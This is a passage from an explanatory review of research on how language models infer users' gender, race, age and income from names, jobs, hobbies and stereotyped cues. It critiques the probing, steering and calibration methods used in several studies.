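After the introduction, each test conversation runs for six rounds. In each round the user mentions a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait and asks for advice, and the chatbot replies. In 250 conversations the user discloses nothing and mentions only neutral items such as bread, water and watching movies.

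Directly after the introduction, the probes consistently predicted "no information", as expected, because they were trained on those same greetings. Six rounds later, the results differed widely between models. Neplenbroek and colleagues report how often the probe predicted each group, averaged over the last five layers, and the remainder must be "no information". For gender, the remainder also includes "non-binary", so the table gives an upper limit for "no information".

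| "No information" after six neutral rounds | Age | Gender | Race | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | at most 3.8% | 56.6% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.6% | at most 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 98.9% | at most 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

The age probes for Gemma and Llama labeled 100% and 90% of these users "child", a category for people under 11. The probes collapsed to this one label even though they could have answered "no information". No plausible population of chatbot users has so many children, and only 22% of the age introductions in the training data came from children. The templates may be partly responsible, because "I often eat bread, it's my favorite food" sounds like something a child would say. Or the activations after six rounds may be so unlike those after a greeting that the probe's answer means little.

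Neplenbroek and colleagues also used a readout that always selects a group. They compared the surprisal of the words for each group, which is −ln of the probability the model assigns to a word as a continuation of the appended sentence. The group with the lowest surprisal is the model's preferred completion. For Llama, this was "female" and "low" income in all the neutral conversations and "white" in 99.6% of them, while the probes for these three attributes almost never predicted a group. For OLMo, it was "male" in 85% and "black" in 94%.

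So a probe can abstain on nearly everyone while the model's next-word probabilities put nearly everyone in the same group. The paper does not report the probabilities needed to judge how serious this is. A model ranks "female" first whether it gives the word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Surprisal also depends on how common a word is in general, which may favor "black".

### A confusion matrix for "no information"

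A confusion matrix shows how often the probe gave each answer for each true category. *Reading Between the Prompts* doesn't include one, but for race the published shares are enough to reconstruct the "no information" column. The table shows how often the probe gave that answer after six neutral rounds.

| The user's introduction stated | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 57% | 100% | 100% |
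| Asian | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Black | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Hispanic | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| White | 0% | 10% | 26% |

OLMo's probe answers "no information" for every user who disclosed nothing, but also for a quarter of the users who stated their race, including almost half of the Black users. How often that answer is right depends on how many users state their race. With equally many conversations in each row, about half of the probe's "no information" answers are wrong. In a population where only 5% of users state their race, about 99% of them would be right. Gemma's probe has the opposite fault. It never answers "no information" for users who stated their race, but it gives that answer for only 57% of those who disclosed nothing.

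The OLMo column also helps to show that the "no information" answer the probe learned from the greetings was not a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty. When users introduced themselves as white, "white" had the lowest surprisal in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 1.6% when users disclosed nothing, so the model had kept the information. The probe still answered "no information" for 26% of the users who had introduced themselves as white.

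All these figures are accuracies or shares of top answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues do not test calibration, so the probability behind a "child" answer could be 0.35 or 0.99. Averaging over five layers also hides differences between them. A share of 20% could mean that one layer gives the label to everybody and the other four give it to nobody. Calibration would be easy to check for the "no information" answer with the existing conversations, because the templates determine which of them contain a disclosure. Checking it for the groups would require real people with known attributes, such as the participants in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026).

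### Stereotyped cues

In other conversations the user still disclosed nothing, but every round included something stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup or beer. Neplenbroek and colleagues collected the associations for food, drinks and hobbies from 141 social science articles, and those for character traits from an existing test of social bias.

The cues changed the output of Gemma's probe the most. It labeled 98.8% of users with Asian-stereotyped interests "Asian", up from 7.4% in the neutral conversations. With the matching cues, "Hispanic" rose from 0% to 89.0% and "female" from 35.6% to 92.6%. Llama's probe gave the "no information" answer more often, but its rates still rose from about zero to 53.8% for "Hispanic", 24.6% for "Asian" and 20.0% for "female". It never labeled a user as having a high or low income. For OLMo's probe, "child" rose from 0.9% to 35.5%,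 and the rates for most other groups hardly changed.

The chatbots' answers depended on how the user asked. When the question was direct, such as "What is my race?", at most 2.4% of answers named the stereotyped group. When the chatbots named no group, they mostly replied that they had no access to personal data unless the user shared it. But when users with Hispanic-stereotyped interests asked Llama indirectly, for example by requesting a story about a festival from their culture, 34.3% of its answers named that group, compared with none after neutral conversations. A model's reply that it lacks this information is therefore weak evidence that it has inferred nothing.

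Neplenbroek and colleagues hold that the model should stay roughly neutral until users say who they are. But according to the articles, the group actually does prefer some of the items, so a calibrated reading would treat them as evidence. Starting from even odds, if each of six independent cues is 1.2 times as common among women as among men, the odds that the user is a woman rise to about 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If each cue is twice as common, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98. Since no real people wrote these messages, the data cannot show which ratio is closer to the truth or whether Gemma's probe overreacts.

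### When the cues contradict the introduction

The model's errors are easier to identify when a user has stated the answer. Suppose that one in a thousand people who write "I am a man" is not a man, and that six hobbies then favor "female" by 64 to 1. The odds are still 999 to 64 that the user is a man, a probability of 0.94, so a well-calibrated reader should rarely abandon the stated answer.

Gemma's probe often changed its label when a user's interests were stereotypical of a group other than the one they had stated. After six neutral rounds, it labeled 99.8% of self-described men "male". After six rounds of stereotypically female interests, it labeled 55.8% "male" and 41.4% "female". The model's surprisal also favored "female" in 50.4% of these conversations, up from 0.4%, so the error isn't confined to the probe. Non-binary users with the same interests were classified as "female" more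 often than "non-binary" (59.8% against 37.1%). For Black users with Hispanic-stereotyped interests, Gemma's probe chose "Hispanic" in 74.2% of conversations and "Black" in 23.9%.

Llama's probe still labeled 99.2% of the users in that last group "Black", but it labeled 38.6% of self-described women with stereotypically male interests "male".

With OLMo, the probe could report conflicting evidence as missing information. When users stated a low income and then mentioned things associated with high earners, the probe answered "low" in 49.5% of conversations and never "high", so it must have answered "no information" in the rest. But the words for a low income had the lowest surprisal in all of these conversations. A dashboard built on this probe would have shown about half of these users' incomes as unknown, even though the model's predictions still favored the income they had stated.

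### Steering towards a group and towards "no information"

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct the user model by steering with the probe's weights for the desired category, as Chen and colleagues had. They steered at ten of the later layers, and only while measuring surprisal and asking the test questions. They multiplied the weights by 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about 100 times smaller.

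Steering towards the user's stated identity worked well. In Gemma's conversations with self-described men who had stereotypically female interests, it raised the share in which "male" was the preferred completion from 51.2% to 100%. Part of this increase is expected, because the probe was trained at the same unfinished sentence. Answers to indirect questions are better evidence, and the share of them that named only men rose from 46.4% to 81.4%. The result was weakest for Llama's non-binary users, whose stated gender was the preferred completion in 53% to 55% of conversations after steering. When the multiplier was too large, a story by Gemma about a male user broke down into repeated phrases about a "son". "A son" is one of the descriptions in the training introductions, which suggests that the direction carries some of their wording along with the idea of a man.

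Steering towards "no information" mostly failed to erase the effect of the stereotyped cues. The readings should have returned to those of the neutral conversations, but several moved further away.

| Lowest surprisal, after cues for the same group | Neutral conversations | Stereotyped cues | Cues and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Female", OLMo | 16.4% | 74.4% | 98.8% |
| "Hispanic", Llama | 0.4% | 74.8% | 84.8% |
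| "Asian", Gemma | 0.8% | 98.4% | 96.0% |

Llama's answers to indirect questions also named the Hispanic group more often after steering, in 42.0% of cases instead of 34.3%. This is probably because of the 42 greetings, since the probe's weights for "no information" separate greetings from sentences that describe a person. Adding those weights makes the activations more like those after a greeting, but it doesn't remove what six rounds about hobbies and food have contributed.

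Removing that contribution directly seems to work better. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models and removed the internal signal associated with a cue. This could suppress the cue's influence on recommendations, often more effectively than prompting the model to ignore demographics. Whether they could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

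## Readings from names, jobs and hobbies

Names and jobs allow a better check of probe readings than the foods and hobbies in Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations, because official statistics show what share of the people with a given name or job are women. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared probe readings with US Census records on names and US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on jobs. They describe the model's representations as "aligned with population statistics". The readings put names and jobs in roughly the right order, but the study does not test whether they are calibrated.

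### Disclosures with decoys

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti probed four open models: Magistral 24B (Mistral, France), Qwen3 14B (Alibaba, China), GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) and OLMo2-1B (the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI). In their 2,500 scripted messages, users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each message also mentions somebody else with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "rich". A text-only classifier could still do well by counting pairs of adjacent words, since "I'm poor" and "is rich" are different pairs.

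They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and fitted one logistic regression per attribute and layer. Nothing at that point prompts the model to name the attribute, whereas Chen and colleagues had read the activations after an unfinished sentence about the user. At the best layer, the AUC over the three attributes was 0.995 for Magistral, 0.999 for Qwen, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo. The probes also worked when users only implied an attribute ("as a single dad"), and they performed almost as well after five or more later turns.

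### Five hundred prompts without a label

The training data also include 500 prompts that disclose nothing about the user, made up of questions people typed into Google and short Python programming tasks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call these prompts "negative samples", but they do not say which of a binary gender probe's two labels a Python task received.

The gender probe's default reading depends on how the 500 prompts were used in fitting it. If they were left out, its reading for a neutral question is extrapolated from disclosures. If they were all labeled "not female", the probe could learn to classify search questions and code as male simply because they look so different from self-introductions. Splitting the prompts at random between the two labels would push the readings towards 0.5. A third class would work like Neplenbroek and colleagues' "no information" category, but the paper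 describes the classifiers as binary.

The published scores make the random split unlikely. With 250 of the neutral prompts on each side, each class would contain 1,250 disclosures and 250 prompts that nobody could classify. AUC is based on pairs of prompts, one from each class, and the probe could only guess when both are neutral, as with Hai and Li's unmarked sentences. That would be true of 1 pair in 36, so the best possible AUC would average 35.5/36, or 0.986. Three of the four models score higher, so a random split is possible only if the 500 prompts did not count towards the scores.

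The study gives readings only for prompts that contain a cue, not for the neutral prompts, so it can't show whether these probes have a sensible default.

### Names are strong cues

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested names using the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common last names among Black and White Americans. They wrote 25 messages per name, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". The probes for Magistral reached an AUC of 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from last names.

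This is much better evidence of a user model than the accuracy on disclosures. A text-only classifier trained on "I'm a man" and "I'm a woman" learns nothing about the name Connor, so the information must come from the language model. The result also shows that the direction for stated gender responds to a cue that only implies gender.

But a common first name such as Connor is a strong cue, because nearly everyone with that name is male. The test also labels each name with the largest group among the people who have it. If 60% of the people with a certain surname are Black, its label is "Black", and a reading of 0.99 can score as well as the correct 0.60. A better test of graded readings would use names such as Taylor and Jordan, which are common among both men and women, and compare each reading with the actual share of people with that name who are men or women.

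### Fifty occupations

Jobs provide a more graded test because the share of women in them ranges from very low to very high. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti chose 50 occupations, wrote 25 messages for each and compared the readings with BLS figures. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Model | Gender reading and women's share of the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
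|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The correlations for gender are high, but a crude stereotype could produce much of them. If a probe only sorted the 50 jobs into the half with more women and the half with fewer, and ordered them at random within each half, its rank correlation with the true shares would average 0.75. The three models' correlations are higher than this, so their readings probably reflect more than a split between "men's jobs" and "women's jobs". These correlations alone don't show how much more, but computing them within each half would.

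The messages also include details beyond the job title, as in one published example, "I work as a nanny, preparing healthy meals and snacks for the children". The mention of children and meals may shift the gender reading by itself, so the correlation may partly reflect how the researchers imagined the work.

The class readings follow wages less closely, especially in Qwen and Magistral, possibly because the probes learned class from users who call themselves rich or poor, and those words describe wealth as much as pay. A nurse and an electrician may earn different wages without either being rich.

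### The right order with the wrong numbers

A badly calibrated probe can still have a perfect rank correlation, as an invented example with three jobs shows. The probe estimates the probability that the user is a woman.

| Women's share | Reading | Log-odds of the share | Log-odds of the reading | Reading after subtracting 3.25 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | −1.39 | 2.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 2.94 | 0.42 |
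| 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 4.60 | 0.79 |

The readings are in the same order as the shares of women, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But the probe labels every user a woman, even in a job where 80% are men. With equally many users in each job, its Brier score is 0.433, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by reading 0.50 for every user. Readings equal to the true shares would score 0.19.

Most of the error is in the default, as the last column shows. Subtracting the same 3.25 logits from every reading brings all three close to the true shares. This probe's readings shift by roughly the right amount from job to job, but they start far too high. Rank correlation can therefore be high whatever the default. *What gives you away* reports a similar pattern, in which "mum of three" lowers a male reading only from 0.94 to 0.50.

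The supplement to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's paper comes closer to a calibration test. For each model, it plots each job's share of women and hourly wage against the readings and adds an isotonic regression, a rising step curve that can replace the bins in a reliability diagram. Where two neighboring jobs are in the wrong order, the curve assigns both the average of their values. For example, if readings of 0.95 and 0.97 belong to jobs with shares of 0.6 and 0.5, each job gets 0.55.

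For the three invented jobs, the isotonic curve would pass through every point. It would convert a reading of 0.90 into a share of 0.20, a useful correction that also shows how wrong the reading was. A close fit means that higher readings go with higher shares, but for a calibrated probe the curve would also have to lie near the diagonal. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report neither the curve's distance from the diagonal nor any other calibration error. They could use the curve to correct the readings, but would have to test it on jobs they had not used to fit it.

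Language models' outputs can rank occupations well but get the numbers wrong. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) had four models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations. The salaries they gave these workers had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.80 with the BLS figures, but all four models greatly overestimated pay in prestigious jobs such as chief executive. DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium typically made every worker in an occupation the same gender. The invented workforces generally exaggerated an occupation's real gender majority, which a rank correlation would barely show.

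The models also got the order of some jobs wrong when ranked by share of women. Women are 23% of chefs in the BLS data, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the four models invented. These chefs are fictional workers, not users, so the figures do not show what a probe would read when a real chef asks for advice.

### Steak, opera and human stereotypes

For hobbies and tastes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a survey from *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, including foods, sports, clothes and music genres. Respondents rated how feminine or masculine, how White or African American, and how working-class or upper-class each item is, on scales from 0 to 100. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote ten messages per item and checked whether the probes ordered pairs of items as the respondents had, counting only pairs with a statistically significant difference in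 ratings.

GPT-OSS matched the respondents on 80.3% of the pairs for gender and race and on 68.3% for class, where chance is 50%. The gender probe scored beer as the most masculine food or drink, followed by hamburgers and steak, and scored salad as the most feminine. The class probe was close to chance for clothes (51.2%) and music (52.6%).

Word embeddings, an older and much simpler technique, also do well here. They give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. *The Geometry of Culture* averaged the differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman" to get a gender direction, then measured how far each item lay along it. Vectors trained on Google News had a correlation of 0.88 with the gender ratings, and in most categories they put more than 80% of the pairs of items in the right order. The high agreement in GPT-OSS is unsurprising given these associations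 between words. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti add the finding that an item the user mentions changes the reading along the same direction as "I'm a woman" does.

Some of the test messages may move the probes for reasons unrelated to the name, job or hobby they mention. The steak example is "I savor the rich, beefy flavor of a well-seasoned steak", and the class probe was trained on people who say they are rich. A high reading for this message could come from the word "rich" rather than from any link between eating steak and class.

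Agreement with these ratings also can't establish calibration, because respondents who give steak a 75 for masculinity are not estimating that 75% of the people who mention it are men. Finding the right reading would require data on how often men and women bring up steak with a chatbot.

### The workforce and the training text

A chatbot's users are a different population from the workforce, and the text from which a model mainly learns about jobs has proportions different from both.

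OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could compare it with the model's readings. From a sample of 10 billion tokens, they collected a thousand snippets for each job and sport. GPT-5 labeled the gender of the person doing the job or sport in each snippet, and its labels agreed closely with a human's in a check on 250 snippets. The share of women in the text had a Pearson correlation of 0.795 with OLMo's gender readings for jobs and 0.776 for sports. A high Pearson correlation means that the points lie close to a rising straight line, but it can be any such line, so these results do not establish calibration either.

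Gender base rates for occupations differ between training text and the workforce. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted gendered words in sentences that mention 220 occupations in Dolma, the training corpus of an earlier OLMo model. Female words were more common than male ones for only 28 of the occupations, and women were underrepresented compared with the BLS figures. The base model's output correlated strongly with the text but mentioned women even less. OLMo 7B Instruct, a version with further training, overrepresented women in most occupations.

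A probe whose outputs matched the gender proportions in Dolma would underestimate women's share of the workforce in most jobs. Its outputs could still correlate well with the proportions in Dolma and in the workforce, because nurses are mostly women and carpenters mostly men in both.

Later stages of training can change how often a model assumes a worker is a woman while largely preserving how jobs rank on that measure. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 jobs without specifying a gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of further training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. An odds ratio of 3.14 is a shift of 1.14 logits, which would raise a probability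 of 0.50 to 0.76. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the versions made the worker a woman more often than women's share of the job in BLS data would predict. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

Gadhia and colleagues could not trace the shift to the data used in the first of these stages. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and mentions of the 15 jobs were mostly about men. The stories in their study are about fictional people, so the user model may not have shifted in the same way. Applying a probe to the same four versions would show whether it did.

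### Career advice and sports

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the inferred gender affects advice. They asked GPT-OSS and GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model, to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one. They used 200 such pairs and repeated each five times. In one condition, the user stated a gender ("As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?"). In the other, the system prompt mentioned a sport the user practices, as though the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier conversation.

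GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the requests that stated a gender, but it answered when the request gave only a sport. According to the paper's text, it then recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases for sports associated with men and in 62.5% for sports associated with women. According to the chart's caption, the figures are shares of *stereotypical* recommendations, which would make 62.5% the share of stereotypically female jobs for sports associated with women. The share of male jobs differs between the two groups of sports by about 20 percentage points on the first reading and 45 on the second.

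Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this stereotyping equivalent to that of GPT-OSS when users state their gender, where the two figures are 68.1% and 61.8%. However, they are comparing different models, and the gap is clearly smaller for GPT-OSS on either reading.

The result also doesn't show that the advice depends on an inferred gender. A boxer and a dancer may get different advice because boxing and dancing suggest different interests and abilities. Holding GPT-OSS's gender representation fixed while changing the sport would separate the two explanations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered the models' guesses about a user's first name, but not the models' career advice. They also didn't include a condition with neither a sport nor a stated gender, which would have shown the default advice.

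In a second test, GPT-OSS was given a user's first name and asked to recommend a sport. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male names. The paper gives no absolute rates, so "twice as often" could mean 40% against 20% or 2% against 1%. The test used only ten names, with 50 repetitions each. A significance test that treats the 500 answers as independent will overstate the evidence if one or two names get unusual recommendations.

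### When a name barely registers

Names had much less effect in a later study of workplace writing. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) started with 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles, one more direct and the other with more of the features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". They then added "Sign off as [name]", using the ten most common names for each gender in the 1990 US Census.

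In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe for the style of the request reached an accuracy of 0.988, while a probe for the gender of the name peaked at 0.717. The style affected the vocabulary and readability of emails and job applications, but the name had no significant effect on the length, vocabulary or readability of the finished documents.

Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but an accuracy of 0.717 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79 if the readings for the two genders form bell-shaped clusters with equal spread. That would still be far below Magistral's AUC of 0.989. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the same pattern for names in OLMo2-1B, which is smaller than the Llama model.

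The placement of the name is a more likely cause. Van Koevering and Field put the name at the end of the prompt and averaged the activations over all the prompt's tokens. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the average mixes a few tokens that can contain information about the name with dozens that can't. The style affects words throughout the request, so averaging dilutes it much less. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used only the activations of the last token, which comes after the name.

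The wording also differs. "My name's Connor" introduces the user, whereas "Sign off as Connor" is an instruction about a document, which an assistant could be writing for someone else. A model could reasonably treat the second as weaker evidence about the user.

Van Koevering and Field report that all the probes performed at chance on the token embeddings, the vectors for individual words before the first layer. This suggests some caution about the probe results. Averaging those vectors gives something close to a compressed count of each word, and the two styles use visibly different words, so a probe for style should have performed well above chance.

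The lack of an effect on the documents also doesn't rule out effects elsewhere, since a name might change which career a chatbot recommends without changing the reading level of a cover letter. The paper attributes its results to GPT-4 unless it names another model, so the unchanged documents probably came from GPT-4 and the weak name signal from Llama.

Still, names have little effect outside sign-offs too. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put first names into a memory note about the user and asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. Names associated with Black and White Americans changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99 between the changes. When asked for the user's race, LLaMA-3.1 8B answered "Black" for only 4.7% to 11.2% of the prompts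 with Black-associated names, depending on the list of names.

Without any cue, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 output "White" for nearly every prompt, while GPT-5.2 output "Unknown". "White" is the best single guess in a country with a White majority. A name can considerably raise the probability that a user is Black without making "Black" the most likely answer, so a probe could rank names well by that probability even in a model that labels almost everyone White.

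## A neutral question read as male: the Llama-3.2-3B study

*What gives you away*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports how probes read gender when a message contains no cue. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not report this for their probes. The post's author applied probes modelled on Chen and colleagues' to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight chatbot from Meta, and got a 0.94 probability that a neutral question came from a man. This result was a by-product of testing how far small changes in wording move the readings.

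### One change at a time

The author started with 48 neutral messages on topics such as travel, cooking, money and tech support, and edited them with help from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Each edited version changes one feature. Some add an emoji, slang, a price word such as "cheapest", an emotional tone or a fact about the user. Others introduce typos, make the grammar more complex, spell out contractions, swap in synonyms or switch from American to British spelling. The author ran all 520 pairs of original and edited messages through the same chat template and recorded how much each edit shifted the logits of probes for age, gender, education, class and mood.

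Chen and colleagues had measured the influence of single words by deleting them. Pairs can also test features that no single word contains, such as writing in lowercase.

Adding an emoji moved the gender reading by 0.62 logits on average, against 0.035 for random edits. The post also gives z-scores for gender: 23.4 for emojis, 14.2 for explicit disclosures, 11.8 for emotional framing, 8.9 for slang, and 7.0 for changes to spelling and punctuation. Emojis may outrank disclosures because the disclosures probably include facts that reveal little about gender, such as the length of a career, and because a z-score depends on how consistent an effect is as well as on its size. One disclosure, "As a mum of three", moved the reading by 2.75 logits, more than four times as far as the average emoji.

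Complex grammar (7.2) and disclosures (6.8) changed the education readings most. British spelling and spelled-out contractions had almost no effect on any attribute. The table shows how often some of the edits changed a probe's top label.

| Edit | Attribute | Pairs with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Gender | 15% of the relevant messages, always male to female |
| Emoji | Class | 25% |
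| Emoji | Mood | 50% |
| Luxury word ("five-star") | Class | 6 of 10 |
| Budget word ("cheapest") | Class | 1 of 16 |
| Lowercase or no punctuation | Education | 7%, downward |
| Typos | Education | 8%, downward with one exception |

These counts depend on where the readings start and how far they move. If nearly all neutral messages start on the male side, few labels can flip from female to male, so the default partly explains why the flips go one way. On average, an emoji lowers a reading of 0.94 only to 0.89, so the messages that flipped must have started closer to 0.5 or moved much further than average.

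The same caution applies to class. The author suspects that luxury and budget words differ in the training text, or that the people who rated the model's answers during training influenced the result. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the seven flips fell at random among the 26 pairs, at least six would be luxury pairs only about 0.5% of the time. But if neutral messages start near the upper boundary of their class, luxury and budget words of equal strength would produce the same lopsided counts. Comparing the luxury and budget shifts in logits would settle this.

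Moving the emoji from the end of the message to the middle kept 89% of its effect on gender and class, so the effect does not come from the emoji being right next to the token that the probes read. The author also copied activations from one message of a pair into the other, layer by layer, to locate the difference between them. In early layers, the difference was concentrated at the edited words. For emojis and disclosures, it typically spread to the rest of the message around layer 16 of 28.

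### The default in log-odds

The post gives gender readings for a neutral question and four phrases. The last column of the table shows what each phrase's reading would be if the same shift were applied to a neutral reading of 0.50.

| Message | Reading for "male" | Log-odds | Shift from neutral | Reading from a 0.50 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.5 | +2.75 | 0.94 |
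| "As a mum of three" | about 0.50 | 0 | −2.75 | 0.06 |
| "My husband and I" | 0.97 | 3.48 | +0.72 | 0.67 |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.19 | 0.55 |

"Dad of three" and "mum of three" have the same weight in opposite directions, but they look very unequal in probabilities. "Dad" raises the reading by less than 0.06, while "mum" lowers it by 0.44.

One reader thought that a 50% male reading for a mum must mean that something was wrong with the method. The author replied that the phrase had not moved the reading far enough from a male default. The probe does start too high, but it also gives too little weight to the phrase. Suppose that one in a thousand people who write "as a mum of three" is a man, in a population with equally many men and women. The phrase should then lower the male reading by about 6.9 logits, enough to take it from 0.94 to below 0.02. The probe moves by only 2.75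 logits, so even if it started at 0.50, it would still give a 6% probability that the writer is a man. A strong penalty on the probe's weights could cause this, since it shrinks every shift.

The husband and wife readings are in the wrong order, as another reader pointed out, since most people who write "my husband and I" are women. The author checked again and confirmed the error, finding a consistent gap of about 0.56 logits. "I have a husband" did read as female, but mentioning a brother, a sister or somebody's name tended to move the reading towards that person's gender. The probe seems to respond partly to gendered words, whoever they describe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's decoys, such as the rich neighbor, discourage this error during training, but the role-played conversations have no comparable safeguard.

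The author concedes in a comment that figures such as 0.94 and 0.97 come from single phrases, not distributions. Scores for neutral messages clearly vary. A request for advice on staying calm during turbulence scores 0.88, which is 0.76 logits lower than the neutral message that scored 0.94. This difference is larger than the gap between the "husband" and "wife" phrases.

The turbulence message is also the post's only demonstration that the reading affects the reply. Adding an emoji changed the reading to 0.90 for female, and the chatbot's answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations towards "male", this emphasis disappeared. The emoji shifted the reading by about 4.2 logits, nearly seven times the average, so the example is atypical. The steering also overshot the original reading of 0.88 for male, reaching 0.998. The author acknowledges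 that one example can't support a general conclusion.

### Three more models

The author then trained new probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B and reran all 520 pairs. Ten kinds of edit and five attributes give 50 effects per model. These effects had Spearman correlations with those in the original model of 0.91 for Gemma, 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 for OLMo. The 31 effects that the author compared had the same direction in all three models, but their sizes varied more. The effect of emojis on inferred gender had a z-score of 22.4 in Gemma, 9.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.4 in OLMo, and the z-score for the effect of grammar on inferred education ranged from 5.8 to 15.0.

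So the sensitivities aren't specific to one small model, but they could still come from the training data if the author retrained the probes on the same role-played conversations. If the role-played women use more emojis than the men, a probe on any of these models can learn to treat an emoji as a sign of a woman.

The replication also doesn't cover the default, because the post gives no reading on a neutral question for the other three models. Their defaults may well differ, since in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study Llama preferred "female" after neutral conversations, while OLMo mostly preferred "male".

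### How quickly readings change in a conversation

The author expects that if a mum kept chatting, the model would eventually read her as a woman. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users and Know It*, a 2025 post, measured how fast the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, changes its reading of a user's age. Its author trained age probes on 600 of Chen and colleagues' conversations, following their method for reading probes, and chose the layer 20 probes for the later tests.

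Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote conversations in which one user replaces another. Each has two messages from a person in one age group, followed by three from a person in another. There were four conversations for each of the 12 ordered pairs of age groups, or 48 in total, and another 48 in which the first user announces the change. The author fed each conversation to Llama-3.2-3B one turn at a time and counted the turns until the probe chose the new user's age group.

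The readings changed almost immediately when the user announced the switch. Without an announcement, the change took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. But an announcement can also indicate the new user's age group. In the published example, a child says his mom is taking over, and the next user introduces herself as "his mother".

The probe labelled adolescents correctly at once, even when the change of user was unannounced. These labels may often be right by accident, because the probe may label any mixture of childish and adult messages "adolescent". In one unannounced switch from a child to an adult, the label was still "adolescent" after the adult had written two messages. Each average also rests on only 12 conversations.

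The results suggest that a default is not permanent, since strong cues can overturn a reading within a few messages. But these conversations contain clear cues from the start, so they don't show what happens to a default when the user reveals nothing. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, the age readings for Gemma and Llama drifted to "child".

### Does the model expect a man?

A reader of *What gives you away* objected that the male default might come from the probe rather than the model, which would make the shifts informative but not the absolute readings. The author replied that Chen and colleagues had trained their probes on equal numbers of men and women, with 94% accuracy, so the probe shouldn't favor men. The author also asked the model directly whether the user was "a male or female" after one neutral message, and it answered "male" 78% of the time. In further experiments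 the probe's reading was 85% male, and the author acknowledged that a bias in the probe might explain the difference.

The 78% is the post's best evidence that the model itself defaults to male, because no probe was involved. But it is hard to compare with the 85%. If both are shares of messages labelled "male", they give little information about the probabilities behind the labels.

The order of the options may also matter, since the model favored the first option in both the gender and age studies. "Male" comes first in the gender question as the author describes it. In the age study, the author asked which group the user belonged to "out of child, adolescent, adult, older adult", and the model overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age. Asking "female or male" would be a simple check. Another reader reported that Claude usually gave 50/50 odds when asked to guess the reader's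 gender in chats about research and software, so the result may also depend on the model.

Machine translation shows a male default too. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) had Llama 2 translate sentences that name a profession but give no clue to the person's gender. Of the translations with a recognisable gender, 85.3% were masculine, compared with 75.2% for TowerInstruct, a model tuned for translation. These figures make a male default in Llama-3.2-3B more plausible, but the masculine is the conventional generic form in many languages, and the person in the sentence isn't the user.

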